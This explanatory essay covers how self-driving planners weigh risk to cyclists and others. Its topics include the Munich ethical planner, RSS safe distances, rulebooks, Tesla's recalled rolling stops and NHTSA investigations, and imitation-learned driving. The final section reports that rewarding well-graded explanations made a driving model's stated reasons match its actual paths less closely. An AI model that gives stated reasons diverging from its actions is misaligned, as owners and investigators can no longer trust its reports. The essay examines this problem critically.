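Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, object to the choice of principles. According to a summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they argue that the planner uses some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The first objection has some force, since Rawls was concerned with the basic institutions of a society, not with single manoeuvres. The second is less damaging, because a weighted sum is meant to settle such conflicts. But it does so by trading the principles off against each other, so a large enough reduction in total risk can justify any amount of inequality.

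In the example, waiting behind the cyclist would probably score better than either pass on every risk term and worse only on the mobility cost. The weight given to risk relative to lost time may therefore matter more to the cyclist than the balance among the four principles.

### Two thousand simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenes from American, European and Chinese roads, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner and with a standard planner that had no risk term. Among the 100 highest risks under each planner, the risk to the car was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, but the risk to vulnerable road users was much lower. Vulnerable road users still bore more risk than the car, because a collision hurts them more.

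Geisslinger repeated the comparison using the survey's weights and added up the harm from every simulated crash. A total of 1 corresponds roughly to one serious injury.

| Planner | The car itself | All other road users | Vulnerable road users among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical (three principles combined) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
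| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The largest improvement came from counting risk at all. Even the selfish planner cut total harm by 46 percent, because avoiding a crash to protect the car also protects whoever it would have hit. Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one then cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half and raised harm to the car by 6 percent. Harm in other vehicles also rose, from 3.16 to 4.23, calculated by subtracting the harm to vulnerable road users from the harm to all other road users.

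The planner that minimised only total risk did about as well as the full combination, with slightly less harm overall and slightly more to vulnerable road users. This suggests that cyclists benefit mainly because the planner gives their risk the same weight as anyone else's and the harm model accounts for how badly a collision would injure them. The equality and worst-off terms added little at these weights. The planner that used only the worst-off term did almost as badly as one that ignored risk, although that term received about a third of the weight in the survey.

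None of the smaller differences is reliable. The totals for the selfish and ethical planners differ by 0.33, a third of one serious injury in 2,000 scenes, so a single crash could reverse the difference.

The other road users in these scenes follow fixed paths and never react to the car. A vehicle behind will run into it without braking, a collision that real drivers usually avoid. The duty to avoid a collision therefore always fell on the car, so the team could not test the responsibility term. Many of the scenes are unusually hard, so the totals don't measure how often such a car would crash in normal traffic. In a 2023 contest on scenes from the same collection, the winning planners solved 36 to 50 percent of the scenes.

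Geisslinger also found that the selfish and ethical planners usually chose such similar paths that the difference was hardly noticeable in a single scene. A passenger who rode in both cars, or a cyclist whom both cars overtook, might not be able to tell them apart. The difference appears only in statistics over many drives or in the code.

### Judgements inside the numbers

Geisslinger and colleagues' harm scale treats death as no worse than a lifelong disability, although they say they deliberately avoid ruling on that question. H is the probability of a serious injury or worse, so a badly broken leg and a death count the same. Once a serious injury is almost certain, extra speed adds almost nothing to H, even though it makes death more likely.

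The scale contains other choices of this kind. The car cannot detect how many people are inside another vehicle, so the formulas give each vehicle one risk, and a full minibus counts no more than a van with only a driver. The team left out age and gender to avoid discrimination, but a frail person suffers more from the same impact, so the planner underestimates the risk to old people. The American data also showed that a crash on the driver's side does more harm than one on the passenger's side, but only because the passenger seat is often empty. The researchers made the two sides equal so that the planner would not sacrifice passengers. This seems fair to passengers, but it makes the estimate less accurate for the many cars without any. Each of these choices is defensible, but an owner who saw only the weights for the four principles would not know about any of them.

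The weights have no agreed source. Geisslinger and colleagues leave them open and say they should come from a social consensus, perhaps one that differs between countries. Who should set them is as much a political question as a technical one. Geisslinger's survey shows how one might collect people's views, but its sample was too narrow to establish what the public thinks. The 247 respondents were 80 percent men and mostly German, and the team reached them largely through LinkedIn and a journal article. Their preferences also varied widely, so an average weight describes few of them.

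The survey asked how to divide risk between two people, but not how much risk is worth taking to arrive sooner. The weight given to risk against travel time helps decide whether the car waits behind the cyclist or passes. Geisslinger set this weight by experiment and kept it fixed throughout the tests.

### Risk from another road user's viewpoint

The Munich planner calculates every collision probability from the car's own data. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that this is not enough. For example, a self-driving car might overtake through another driver's blind spot and then pull in ahead. The car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and calculates a low risk, but the other driver has had no chance to predict the manoeuvre.

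They criticise the Munich planner for treating the probability and severity of a collision as the same from both sides. The criticism about severity seems mistaken, because the Munich formula gives each party its own change in speed and has separate curves for protected and unprotected people. The criticism about probability is sound, and it concerns the actual chance of a collision as well as the other driver's feelings, since someone who has not noticed the car is more likely to steer into it.

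Their own planner estimates how uncertain each road user is about the car's next movements and calculates a second risk from that road user's viewpoint. It can minimise the car's own risk, the risk from the others' viewpoints, or the average of the two, which they call collective risk. They compared these settings in 683 simulated scenes: 547 at T-junctions, 71 at merges and 65 from recordings of an American highway.

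Compared with the selfish setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The setting that considered only the other road users did worst overall, because it put the car at much more risk without reliably helping anyone else. The collective planner drove more assertively when the other road users could predict the car well. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap, but it waited for a wider one when they were less certain about the car's movements.

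These percentages are changes in calculated risk, not in crashes, and the researchers judged the planner by the same quantity it was minimising. Tolksdorf and colleagues also had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at three levels, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. As in the Munich tests, other road users did not react to the car. The results show that the viewpoint changes the car's behaviour, but they do not yet show that a real car could work out what other drivers have noticed.

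### Learning the same costs by trial and error

Developers can also use the Munich formulas to train a neural network. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulator and gradually learns to favour those that bring a high reward. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a driving system this way at the Technical University of Dresden. They rewarded it for progress, speed and a smooth ride, and calculated a separate cost from the Munich harm model and the terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off. They trained the system to maximise its reward while keeping the accumulated cost under a limit.

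Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the cost was nearly always close to zero and gave the network little to learn from. Li and Okhrin therefore replayed the most informative moments more often during training. They trained the system on 1,300 real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others.

Under the strictest cost limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 in the ethical version, compared with 0.099 in the selfish version, which counted only the car's own risk, and 0.398 in a comparison system without any risk cost. The car's own risk was also lowest in the ethical version, at 0.029, compared with 0.041 in the selfish version and 0.082 in the comparison system. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car, which held under two of their three cost limits. Under the loosest limit, the car's own risk was lower in the selfish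 version, at 0.025, than in the ethical version, at 0.031.

The benefit also depended on the training method. When Li and Okhrin removed the network's memory of recent moments, the ethical version put others at more risk than the selfish one under the strictest limit (0.213 against 0.158). The same happened, by a smaller margin, when they stopped replaying the informative moments. Results also varied a lot from scene to scene, so 75 scenes provide only weak evidence for ranking the versions.

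One test is close to the case of the cyclist and the truck. The car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The system without a risk cost tried to squeeze past, while the ethical version stayed behind. This is encouraging, but the simulator gave the car perfect information about everyone around it. The risk calculation for pedestrians and cyclists used their actual recorded movements with some noise added, whereas a real car would have to predict those movements.

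Some of the moral weights in this system are outside the part that Li and Okhrin call ethical. The ordinary reward function gives 25 points for reaching the destination. It deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for driving off the road. These numbers help shape how the car drives, though they are probably just values that made the training work, not estimates of what a life is worth.

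Li and Okhrin write that engineers could protect vulnerable road users more strongly by adjusting the weights. An engineer can change a weight in the Munich planner and see the new scores at once. The Dresden system uses its weights only during training, so an engineer who changes one must retrain the network and test what it has learned.

### Use in real cars

No carmaker or taxi operator appears to have disclosed that its cars use equality, worst-off or responsibility terms. Geisslinger wrote that neither industry nor research had yet solved how to build ethics into driving algorithms. When the Munich planner appeared in a journal, the team had validated it only in simulation and planned to test it on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR, according to the university's announcement (TUM, 2023).

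Companies may still use something similar under another name. A planner that penalizes coming near a cyclist more than coming near a truck divides risk between them, whether or not its engineers consider the penalties ethical weights. The Munich team's weights are public, but a buyer usually can't look up the corresponding numbers for a car on sale.

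## Safety distances and traffic rules as limits

The Munich planner weighs most of its aims against each other in a single score, but it also has a limit on acceptable risk. Engineers can build much more of a planner from such limits, and from ranked rules where the higher rule applies when two conflict.

### Constraints and ranked rules

An engineer can discourage a trajectory by adding a penalty to its score, or exclude it with a constraint. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why a very high penalty is a poor substitute for a constraint. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian adds 1,000 points and each sharp turn of the wheel adds one. In principle, the planner would hit the pedestrian to avoid 1,001 sharp turns. Raising the pedestrian penalty to a million points makes the two so unequal that the calculation can become unstable and make the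 car swing between extreme commands. A constraint removes every trajectory that hits somebody, however abruptly the car has to steer instead.

Gerdes and Thornton liken costs to consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, and constraints to deontological ethics, which judges it by rules. They want the same car to use both costs and constraints.

Sometimes every available trajectory breaks some constraint. The mathematical problem then has no solution, but the car still has to do something. Engineers usually handle this with "soft" constraints. The software satisfies a soft constraint if any trajectory can, and otherwise applies a very large penalty for breaking it. Engineers can rank constraints by giving some larger penalties than others. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that a car should give top priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then anything else.

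This ranking needs much less information than the Munich harm model because the software only has to recognise what kind of object is ahead. But a car that followed it strictly would crash into another vehicle at high speed rather than lightly hit a pedestrian. Gerdes and Thornton accept that some outcomes will be worse than those a full calculation of harm would produce, and think society might tolerate this in rare cases in return for clear priorities.

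Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a more general method, which they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule has a formula that measures how badly a trajectory violates it. The formula for a 45 km/h limit, for example, can multiply the time spent above the limit by the largest excess, so that when a car has to speed, speeding less still counts as a smaller violation. A "rulebook" puts the rules in order of priority. Once the engineers have ranked all of them, the planner compares trajectories on the highest rule and uses lower ones only to break ties.

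One of their examples is close to the problem of passing a cyclist. A car meets an obstacle and has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The highest-ranked rule is not to get stuck, which eliminates path a. The car then squeezes past the obstacle on path b if staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle, or crosses the line on path c if the order is reversed. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set such priorities after a public debate, and leave only the remaining choices to developers.

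Ranking the rules removes the need for weights, but somebody still has to set numerical limits, such as how close is too close. Censi and colleagues suggest that the car could learn this distance from data and so adapt to the local driving culture, while the safety rules stay at the top. But for a cyclist the distance is itself a matter of safety, and a car that learned it from impatient drivers would pass as closely as they do.

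### Mobileye's safe distance

The best-known set of limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present it as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It has five basic rules:

- Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
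- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on the right of way if others fail to give it.
- Take care where the view is limited.
- Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The first rule requires a following distance that is safe even if the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the rear car is still accelerating when this happens. It takes some time to respond, and then it brakes until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

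d_min = v_r × ρ + ½ × a_accel × ρ² + (v_r + a_accel × ρ)² / (2 × a_rear) − v_f² / (2 × a_front)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a_accel is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car must then brake at a_rear or harder, and a_front is the hardest braking it expects from the car ahead.

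Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response takes one second, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, and the front car may brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 metres before it starts to brake, by which time it is doing 22 m/s. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 60.5 metres, so the gap must be

21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

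If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs only 40.3 metres after the response, and the gap shrinks to 36.3 metres.

If the safe gap assumes that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², one lane can carry about 1,180 cars an hour, each 4.5 metres long. Assuming 6 m/s² shortens the gap and raises the capacity to about 1,760. But the shorter gap is safe only if the rear car does brake that hard. If worn tyres limit it to 4 m/s², it will hit the stationary car ahead at about 46 km/h in the worst case. Even if the brakes work as assumed, harder braking is rougher on the occupants and gives the driver behind less time to react.

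The assumption about the front car involves a similar trade-off. To allow for the front car stopping dead, the rear car would need a gap of 81.5 metres instead of 56.5. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that such caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They argue that regulators should set these values, perhaps with different ones for human drivers and for wet or icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a line between acceptable assertive driving and unacceptable aggressive driving, and treats that line as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

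In 2022 IEEE, an international association of engineers, published a related standard, IEEE 2846. It lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake, but it does not set values for them. Two manufacturers can therefore both follow the standard and keep different distances.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous as soon as the gap falls below the minimum. The rear car then has to brake after its response time, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always does this will never hit the car ahead, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a computer-checked proof that the rules for following another car prevent collisions. These proofs cover only the car's decisions, so they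 don't rule out a crash if the sensors miss the car ahead.

### Not to blame and least harm

RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, which is different from minimising harm. Censi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that cannot stop before an obstacle in its lane and could avoid it only by swerving into an oncoming vehicle. If the highest rule is to avoid collisions for which the car would be at fault, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. They say this example fully captures the idea behind RSS.

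A car that puts avoiding fault first stays in its lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle, which is easy to defend if the obstacle ahead is a fallen crate. But the car would also hit a pedestrian who had stepped out without looking, even if swerving would only scrape the oncoming vehicle. The Munich planner's responsibility term can only reduce the weight of the risk to a careless person, while a strict ranking ignores that risk whenever avoiding it would put the car at fault.

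RSS divides blame the way it does partly for mathematical convenience. The car works out its duty towards each nearby vehicle separately, then obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This is quick, but it works only if the duties never conflict. RSS therefore doesn't require a driver to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because the driver might also have to brake for a car ahead.

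Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that nobody can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. On a busy motorway, a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them swerves into it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay parked. They also prove that if everybody followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no crashes. Avoiding blame would then also minimise harm.

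They also defend RSS on the grounds that engineers can check it. A company would need to drive about 30 billion test miles to show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours, and it would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Engineers can check a distance rule in the code, and after a crash investigators can ask whether the car followed it.

The argument that assumes everyone follows the rules is weak on streets where children play. RSS partly allows for this, since it requires cars to compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes and to take care where they cannot see. How much harm a car can do without being to blame therefore depends on which mistakes count as reasonable. If a car must allow for a child running out from between parked vehicles, it has to slow down beforehand and is to blame if it doesn't.

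### Breaking the law by design

People seldom treat traffic laws as strict constraints, although the laws seem like natural ones. Gerdes and Thornton note that American drivers routinely exceed the speed limit, roll through stop signs and cross a double yellow line to get around a parked van. They suggest giving driving software strict rules against collisions and a penalty for breaking traffic laws, which it would weigh against other goals.

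In Gerdes and Thornton's simulation of a blocked lane, a car that treated both lane edges as hard constraints stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, which lengthened the obstruction for the traffic behind it. With soft constraints, the car could pass on the left if nothing was coming, or use the shoulder. Where the view ahead is poor, Gerdes and Thornton would keep the penalty for crossing the line high, because the car might not detect oncoming traffic in time.

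A similar choice arose when a Tesla running an early version of "Full Self-Driving" came up behind a cyclist on a road where a double line prohibited overtaking. The Tesla stayed behind the cyclist, while a human driver overtook illegally. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, simulated this case with a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. They scored four options from the viewpoints of a policymaker who wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to avoid delay, and a cyclist who wants space and dislikes being followed.

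With equal weights for the three viewpoints, passing with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. With other weights, other options scored highest. This result is weak support for close passes, because the formulas barely penalise them. Passing a metre closer than the safe distance lowers the cyclist's safety score by only 18 percent at that moment, and averaging over the whole manoeuvre further reduces the effect of a brief close pass.

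Speeding is harder to justify than crossing an empty lane. A car that keeps to the limit while everyone else exceeds it may annoy other drivers and lead them to overtake. According to Gerdes and Thornton, Google programmed its early self-driving cars to exceed the limit where doing so increased safety. But higher speed makes any collision worse, and a fleet that keeps pace with speeding traffic helps make speeding normal. Gerdes and Thornton admit that programming a car to bend the law systematically is unsettling.

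Tesla's "rolling stops" are the clearest known example of software in customers' cars that was designed to break a traffic law. The software let cars pass through some four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla mentioned rolling stops in its description of one of its driving profiles. In early 2022, after talks with NHTSA, the company recalled almost 54,000 cars and removed the function with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. The recall shows that a common habit of human drivers can count as a safety defect when a manufacturer programs it into a car.

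### Breaking the law by mistake

Software can also break traffic laws because it misreads the road. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by Teslas using "Full Self-Driving", separately from its investigation into how the software drives in poor visibility. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The two most common complaints were that cars ran red lights and entered oncoming lanes.

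In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and collided with another vehicle. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely before driving on. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A driver in Houston complained that the car ran red lights and stopped at green ones, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. That looks like an error in reading the signals rather than a decision to save time.

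Since the driver remains responsible at Level 2, NHTSA is asking whether the software made these moves so suddenly that even an attentive driver had no chance to stop them. By December 2025 the agency had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with the signals the software detected, the path it planned and any warning it gave. The agency also wants to know how many miles customers have driven with the system switched on. Without that figure, it cannot work out from the 80 reports how often the software breaks the law.

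Tesla's answers were due in January 2026, but NHTSA gave the company until 13 April to hand over its internal tests and details of its software changes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). The two had also held a series of meetings, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). NHTSA does not appear to have ordered a recall or closed the case since then.

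Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports a later crash in which a Model 3 went through a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on.

The newest case concerns Tesla's driverless taxis, not customers' cars. A petition that NHTSA received on 23 September 2026 alleges that the taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and lists four incidents, with no crashes or injuries. The petitioner supplied three videos. The evidence is thin, but speed matters a great deal where children cross the road. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

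In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 taxis because they could drive past stopped school buses while children were getting on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations even after Waymo updated the software. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo's taxis were driving more assertively than before, which the company considered necessary in busy cities. There appears to be no public evidence that this change caused the school-bus violations.

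### Whether a car should ever break a rule

The case for exceptions is strongest when obeying a rule would put somebody in danger. Few people would want a car to hit a pedestrian rather than cross a solid line into an empty lane. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) discusses the rare situations in which safety, mobility and the traffic code conflict. Gerdes, one of the co-authors, worked with Ford on whether the company's policy of always following the law could apply to automated driving. In *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an interview published by the Stanford institute HAI, Gerdes looks for the answer in the social contract among drivers, as set out in traffic laws and the courts' interpretation of them. On that view, the law may already include sensible exceptions.

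Exceptions that only save time are much harder to defend. The occupants gain a few seconds, while people outside the car bear most of the added risk. Those people rely on the rules to predict what the car will do, so someone stepping off the kerb at a stop sign expects it to stop. A rolling stop is safe only if the software detects everyone nearby, and detectors miss children more often than adults. A full stop gives the software more time to detect a child and the child more time to react.

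The case against letting cars break traffic rules is stronger at scale, because a manufacturer that programs a rolling stop repeats it in every car. Another objection is that at Level 2 the customer may get the ticket. But forbidding every exception has a drawback, since a car may be able to give a cyclist on a two-lane road more room if it can cross the center line. A reasonable compromise would let cars break a rule to reduce danger to others but not merely to arrive sooner, and would require manufacturers to publish a list of the exceptions. Engineers can write such a list for a planner with explicit rules.

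## Driving learned from human examples

Developers train a neural network on recordings of people driving until it drives much as those people did, including at stop signs and around cyclists. The network contains no list of permitted exceptions to traffic rules.

### From recorded drives to a predicted path

In imitation learning, each training example pairs images from the car's cameras with the path its human driver then took. The network receives the images and predicts a path. A formula measures how far that path is from the human's, and the training software slightly changes the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. The software repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

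The chipmaker NVIDIA describes one such system in unusual detail in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The company used 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. The model takes two seconds of video and predicts about the next six seconds of driving, as an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second.

Suppose that 70 of every 100 recorded drivers pass a cyclist at 0.8 metres and the other 30 at 1.5 metres. If training minimises the squared error, the network will pass at the average, 1.01 metres, which none of the drivers did. If it minimises the absolute error, the network will pass at the median, 0.8 metres. Alpamayo-R1 can produce a range of paths for the same scene, because it starts from random numbers and refines them into a path. A model of that kind would pass at 0.8 metres about 70 percent of the time. The choice among these methods affects how much room cyclists get, though an engineer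 can make it without thinking about cyclists.

Imitation alone often isn't enough. In a recorded clip, the other road users don't react to the network's choices, and small errors never get the chance to build up. Developers therefore often continue with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's version generates several paths for the same scene and compares each path's reward with the group's average:

advantage = reward of this path − average reward of the group

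Training then makes the model more likely to choose paths with a positive advantage. If every path it generates passes the cyclist at about 0.8 metres, training does little to move its paths further out.

A penalty for close passes can counteract the recorded habit. Let d be the passing distance in metres, and suppose that for distances up to 1.5 metres training minimises

(d − 0.8)² + k × (1.5 − d)

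The first part pulls the car towards the human's 0.8 metres, and the second penalises every centimetre short of 1.5 metres. The total is lowest at d = 0.8 + k/2, so the car leaves 1 metre when k is 0.4 and 1.3 metres when k is 1. The weight k, like the one in the Dresden system, is used only during training.

The path reward in *Alpamayo-R1* has three parts: closeness to the human's path, a collision penalty and a penalty for jerky movement. The collision penalty is all or nothing, so it is the same whether the car misses a cyclist by ten centimetres or by two metres. The formula also does not distinguish between hitting a cyclist and hitting a parked van. Even so, adding a safety reward in NVIDIA's tests reduced the share of scenes with a close encounter from 6.2 to 3.7 percent, while the average distance from the human's path rose only from 1.92 to 1.94 metres.

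### Whose driving, and which clips

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, argues that learning from people is the best way to give a car values. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) gives the example of a large puddle on a two-way road. The car can drive through it or go around it in the oncoming lane, and Elluswamy thinks it is very hard to write down how much worse one is than the other. A person who can see that the road is empty goes around. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and concludes that networks trained on human data learn values "aligned with what humans value".

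But what drivers do can differ from what people value, for example at stop signs. Tesla had removed its programmed rolling stops after the 2022 recall. In a 2023 demonstration of version 12 of "Full Self-Driving", the first version built around a learned planner, the car slowed at a stop sign and rolled over the line. According to InsideEVs, Elluswamy explained that only 0.5 percent of drivers in Tesla's data came to a full stop. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company then trained the network specifically to stop, because regulators insisted.

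Tesla's software learns from selected examples of its customers' driving. *Cars that learn from humans*, an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, quotes Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff as saying that the company used examples from human drivers only "when they handled a situation well". Human graders, many of them in Buffalo, New York, scored the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Passengers award those stars, so a driver can earn five for a smooth, quick ride even if the car passes every cyclist at 0.8 metres.

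The *Alpamayo-R1* paper says that NVIDIA's human annotators discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving from the set they label. That set makes up roughly a tenth of the 700,000 clips used to teach the model to give reasons, and other AI models label the rest. One category of clips teaches the model when not to stop for pedestrians who want to cross, either because the car has the right of way or because the pedestrians wave it through.

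A filter that judges one clip at a time will probably miss unfairness. If drivers stop less often for Black pedestrians waiting at the kerb, each clip of a car driving on may look ordinary. To see the pattern, graders would need to compare many clips and know the race of the pedestrians each driver passed.

According to Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Tesla had no Chinese data when it first shipped its driving software in China. Elluswamy presents this as proof of how well the network generalises, and it is impressive. It also means that, at launch, Chinese cyclists shared the road with cars trained on drivers from elsewhere.

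### What the companies have disclosed

Tesla's network takes video, navigation data and the car's own motion as input and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. The older version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving, and Musk said version 12 had basically none of it. Tesla switched city driving to the learned system first and the rest at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). By June 2026 the software was in 1.3 million vehicles. The company selects unusual moments from its customers' driving for training, then tests and trains new versions in a simulator that is itself a neural network. Elluswamy did not mention a separate rule-based check on the path in his 2025 talk.

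The London company Wayve built its system around a neural network from the start, when Tesla still used hand-written rules, according to Fortune. Wayve sells the software to carmakers such as Nissan, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, wants one general model that adapts quickly to each customer's needs. A driving pattern in that model could therefore appear in several brands of car. It is unclear whether Wayve's system includes a separate rule-based check.

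In the Level 2 system NVIDIA developed for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a learned network does the driving, and NVIDIA says a "parallel classical safety stack" acts as a guardrail. Alpamayo is a separate family of open models for developers. The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and NVIDIA suggests using it as a "teacher" for smaller models that run in the car. The company also offers a simulator for reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* explains that the simulator comes with default reward functions, which developers can replace. A carmaker that keeps the defaults accepts the trade-offs built into them, perhaps without discussing them.

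Waymo's driverless taxis combine the two approaches. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a large model whose parts are trained together but which also produces explicit lists of objects and road features. Another model, the Critic, flags poor driving and helps supply the rewards and penalties in simulation. Waymo used to rely heavily on human driving data but now has far more data from its own cars. Much of the judgement about good driving therefore now comes from the Critic instead of human examples. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) lists safety, obedience to traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking among the things the Critic assesses, but does not state how much each one counts.

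A separate validation layer in the car, itself partly AI, also checks every path that Waymo's model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo says this is necessary because it is hard to understand how a purely end-to-end system makes decisions. This check should catch a path that risks a collision or runs a red light, but it may let the car pass a cyclist at a distance that is legal but closer than the cyclist would like.

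Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that rivals' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, since even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo competes with those rivals, but the risk of hallucination does make a separate check useful. Tesla counters that hand-built boundaries between modules lose information and limit how well the whole system can drive.

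### No number for the cyclist

An engineer cannot look up how much room a learned system gives cyclists, because the system has no stored passing distance. That room depends on billions of parameters that training adjusted together, and these also help the car stop at lights, follow bends and avoid potholes. The distance can vary with the cyclist's position, the width of the road and the traffic behind.

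The maker knows its reward formula and can search its training data, but it can't tell from either what the network learned. In the example above, a k of 1 should produce a gap of 1.3 metres. The actual gap will also depend on how many clips showed cyclists, what else earned a reward and how well the training worked, so the maker has to measure it, much as an outsider would, though with better tools.

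The network may also have learned to produce the right behaviour from an irrelevant cue. Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's system reduces about two billion pieces of input to two outputs, and warns that it might learn to associate braking with shaking tree branches. A car with this fault could still brake correctly in every test that included trees.

If the gap turns out to be too small, the maker has to retrain the network with new clips or a new penalty.

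### Looking inside

Developers have proposed several ways to make these networks easier to understand. One is an attention map, which colours the parts of the camera image that the network weighted most heavily. A bright patch over a cyclist suggests that the network registered them, but it doesn't show how much room the car will give them. The highlighted part of the image may not even affect the car's path. To find out, a researcher has to remove the cyclist from the image and see whether the car drives differently.

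Intermediate outputs are more useful. Tesla's network can also predict objects, traffic lights and the three-dimensional shape of the scene. If the car parks too close to another one, engineers can check whether it misjudged the geometry. They can also tell whether a car failed to see a cyclist or saw the cyclist and chose to pass too close, which would be valuable after a crash. But these outputs are byproducts, and Elluswamy says only the control actions ultimately matter in the car. The network could predict a cyclist correctly and still steer as if nobody were there. Waymo, however, uses its explicit objects to validate the path while driving, so they directly affect what the car may do.

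### Reasons in words

Some newer models write a reason, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck", before they produce a path. This is attractive because an owner could read the reason, but it would explain the path only if it influenced the path.

Training a model to give better reasons for its driving can make those reasons match its driving less closely. In one of NVIDIA's experiments, another AI model graded the stated reasons from 0 to 5. Rewarding only good reasons raised the average grade from 3.1 to 4.5 but lowered the score for consistency between reason and path from 0.62 to 0.53. When NVIDIA also rewarded consistency, that score rose to 0.85 and the grade stayed at 4.5. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that without a penalty for inconsistency, a model can state that it is yielding to a vulnerable road user while its path does the opposite.

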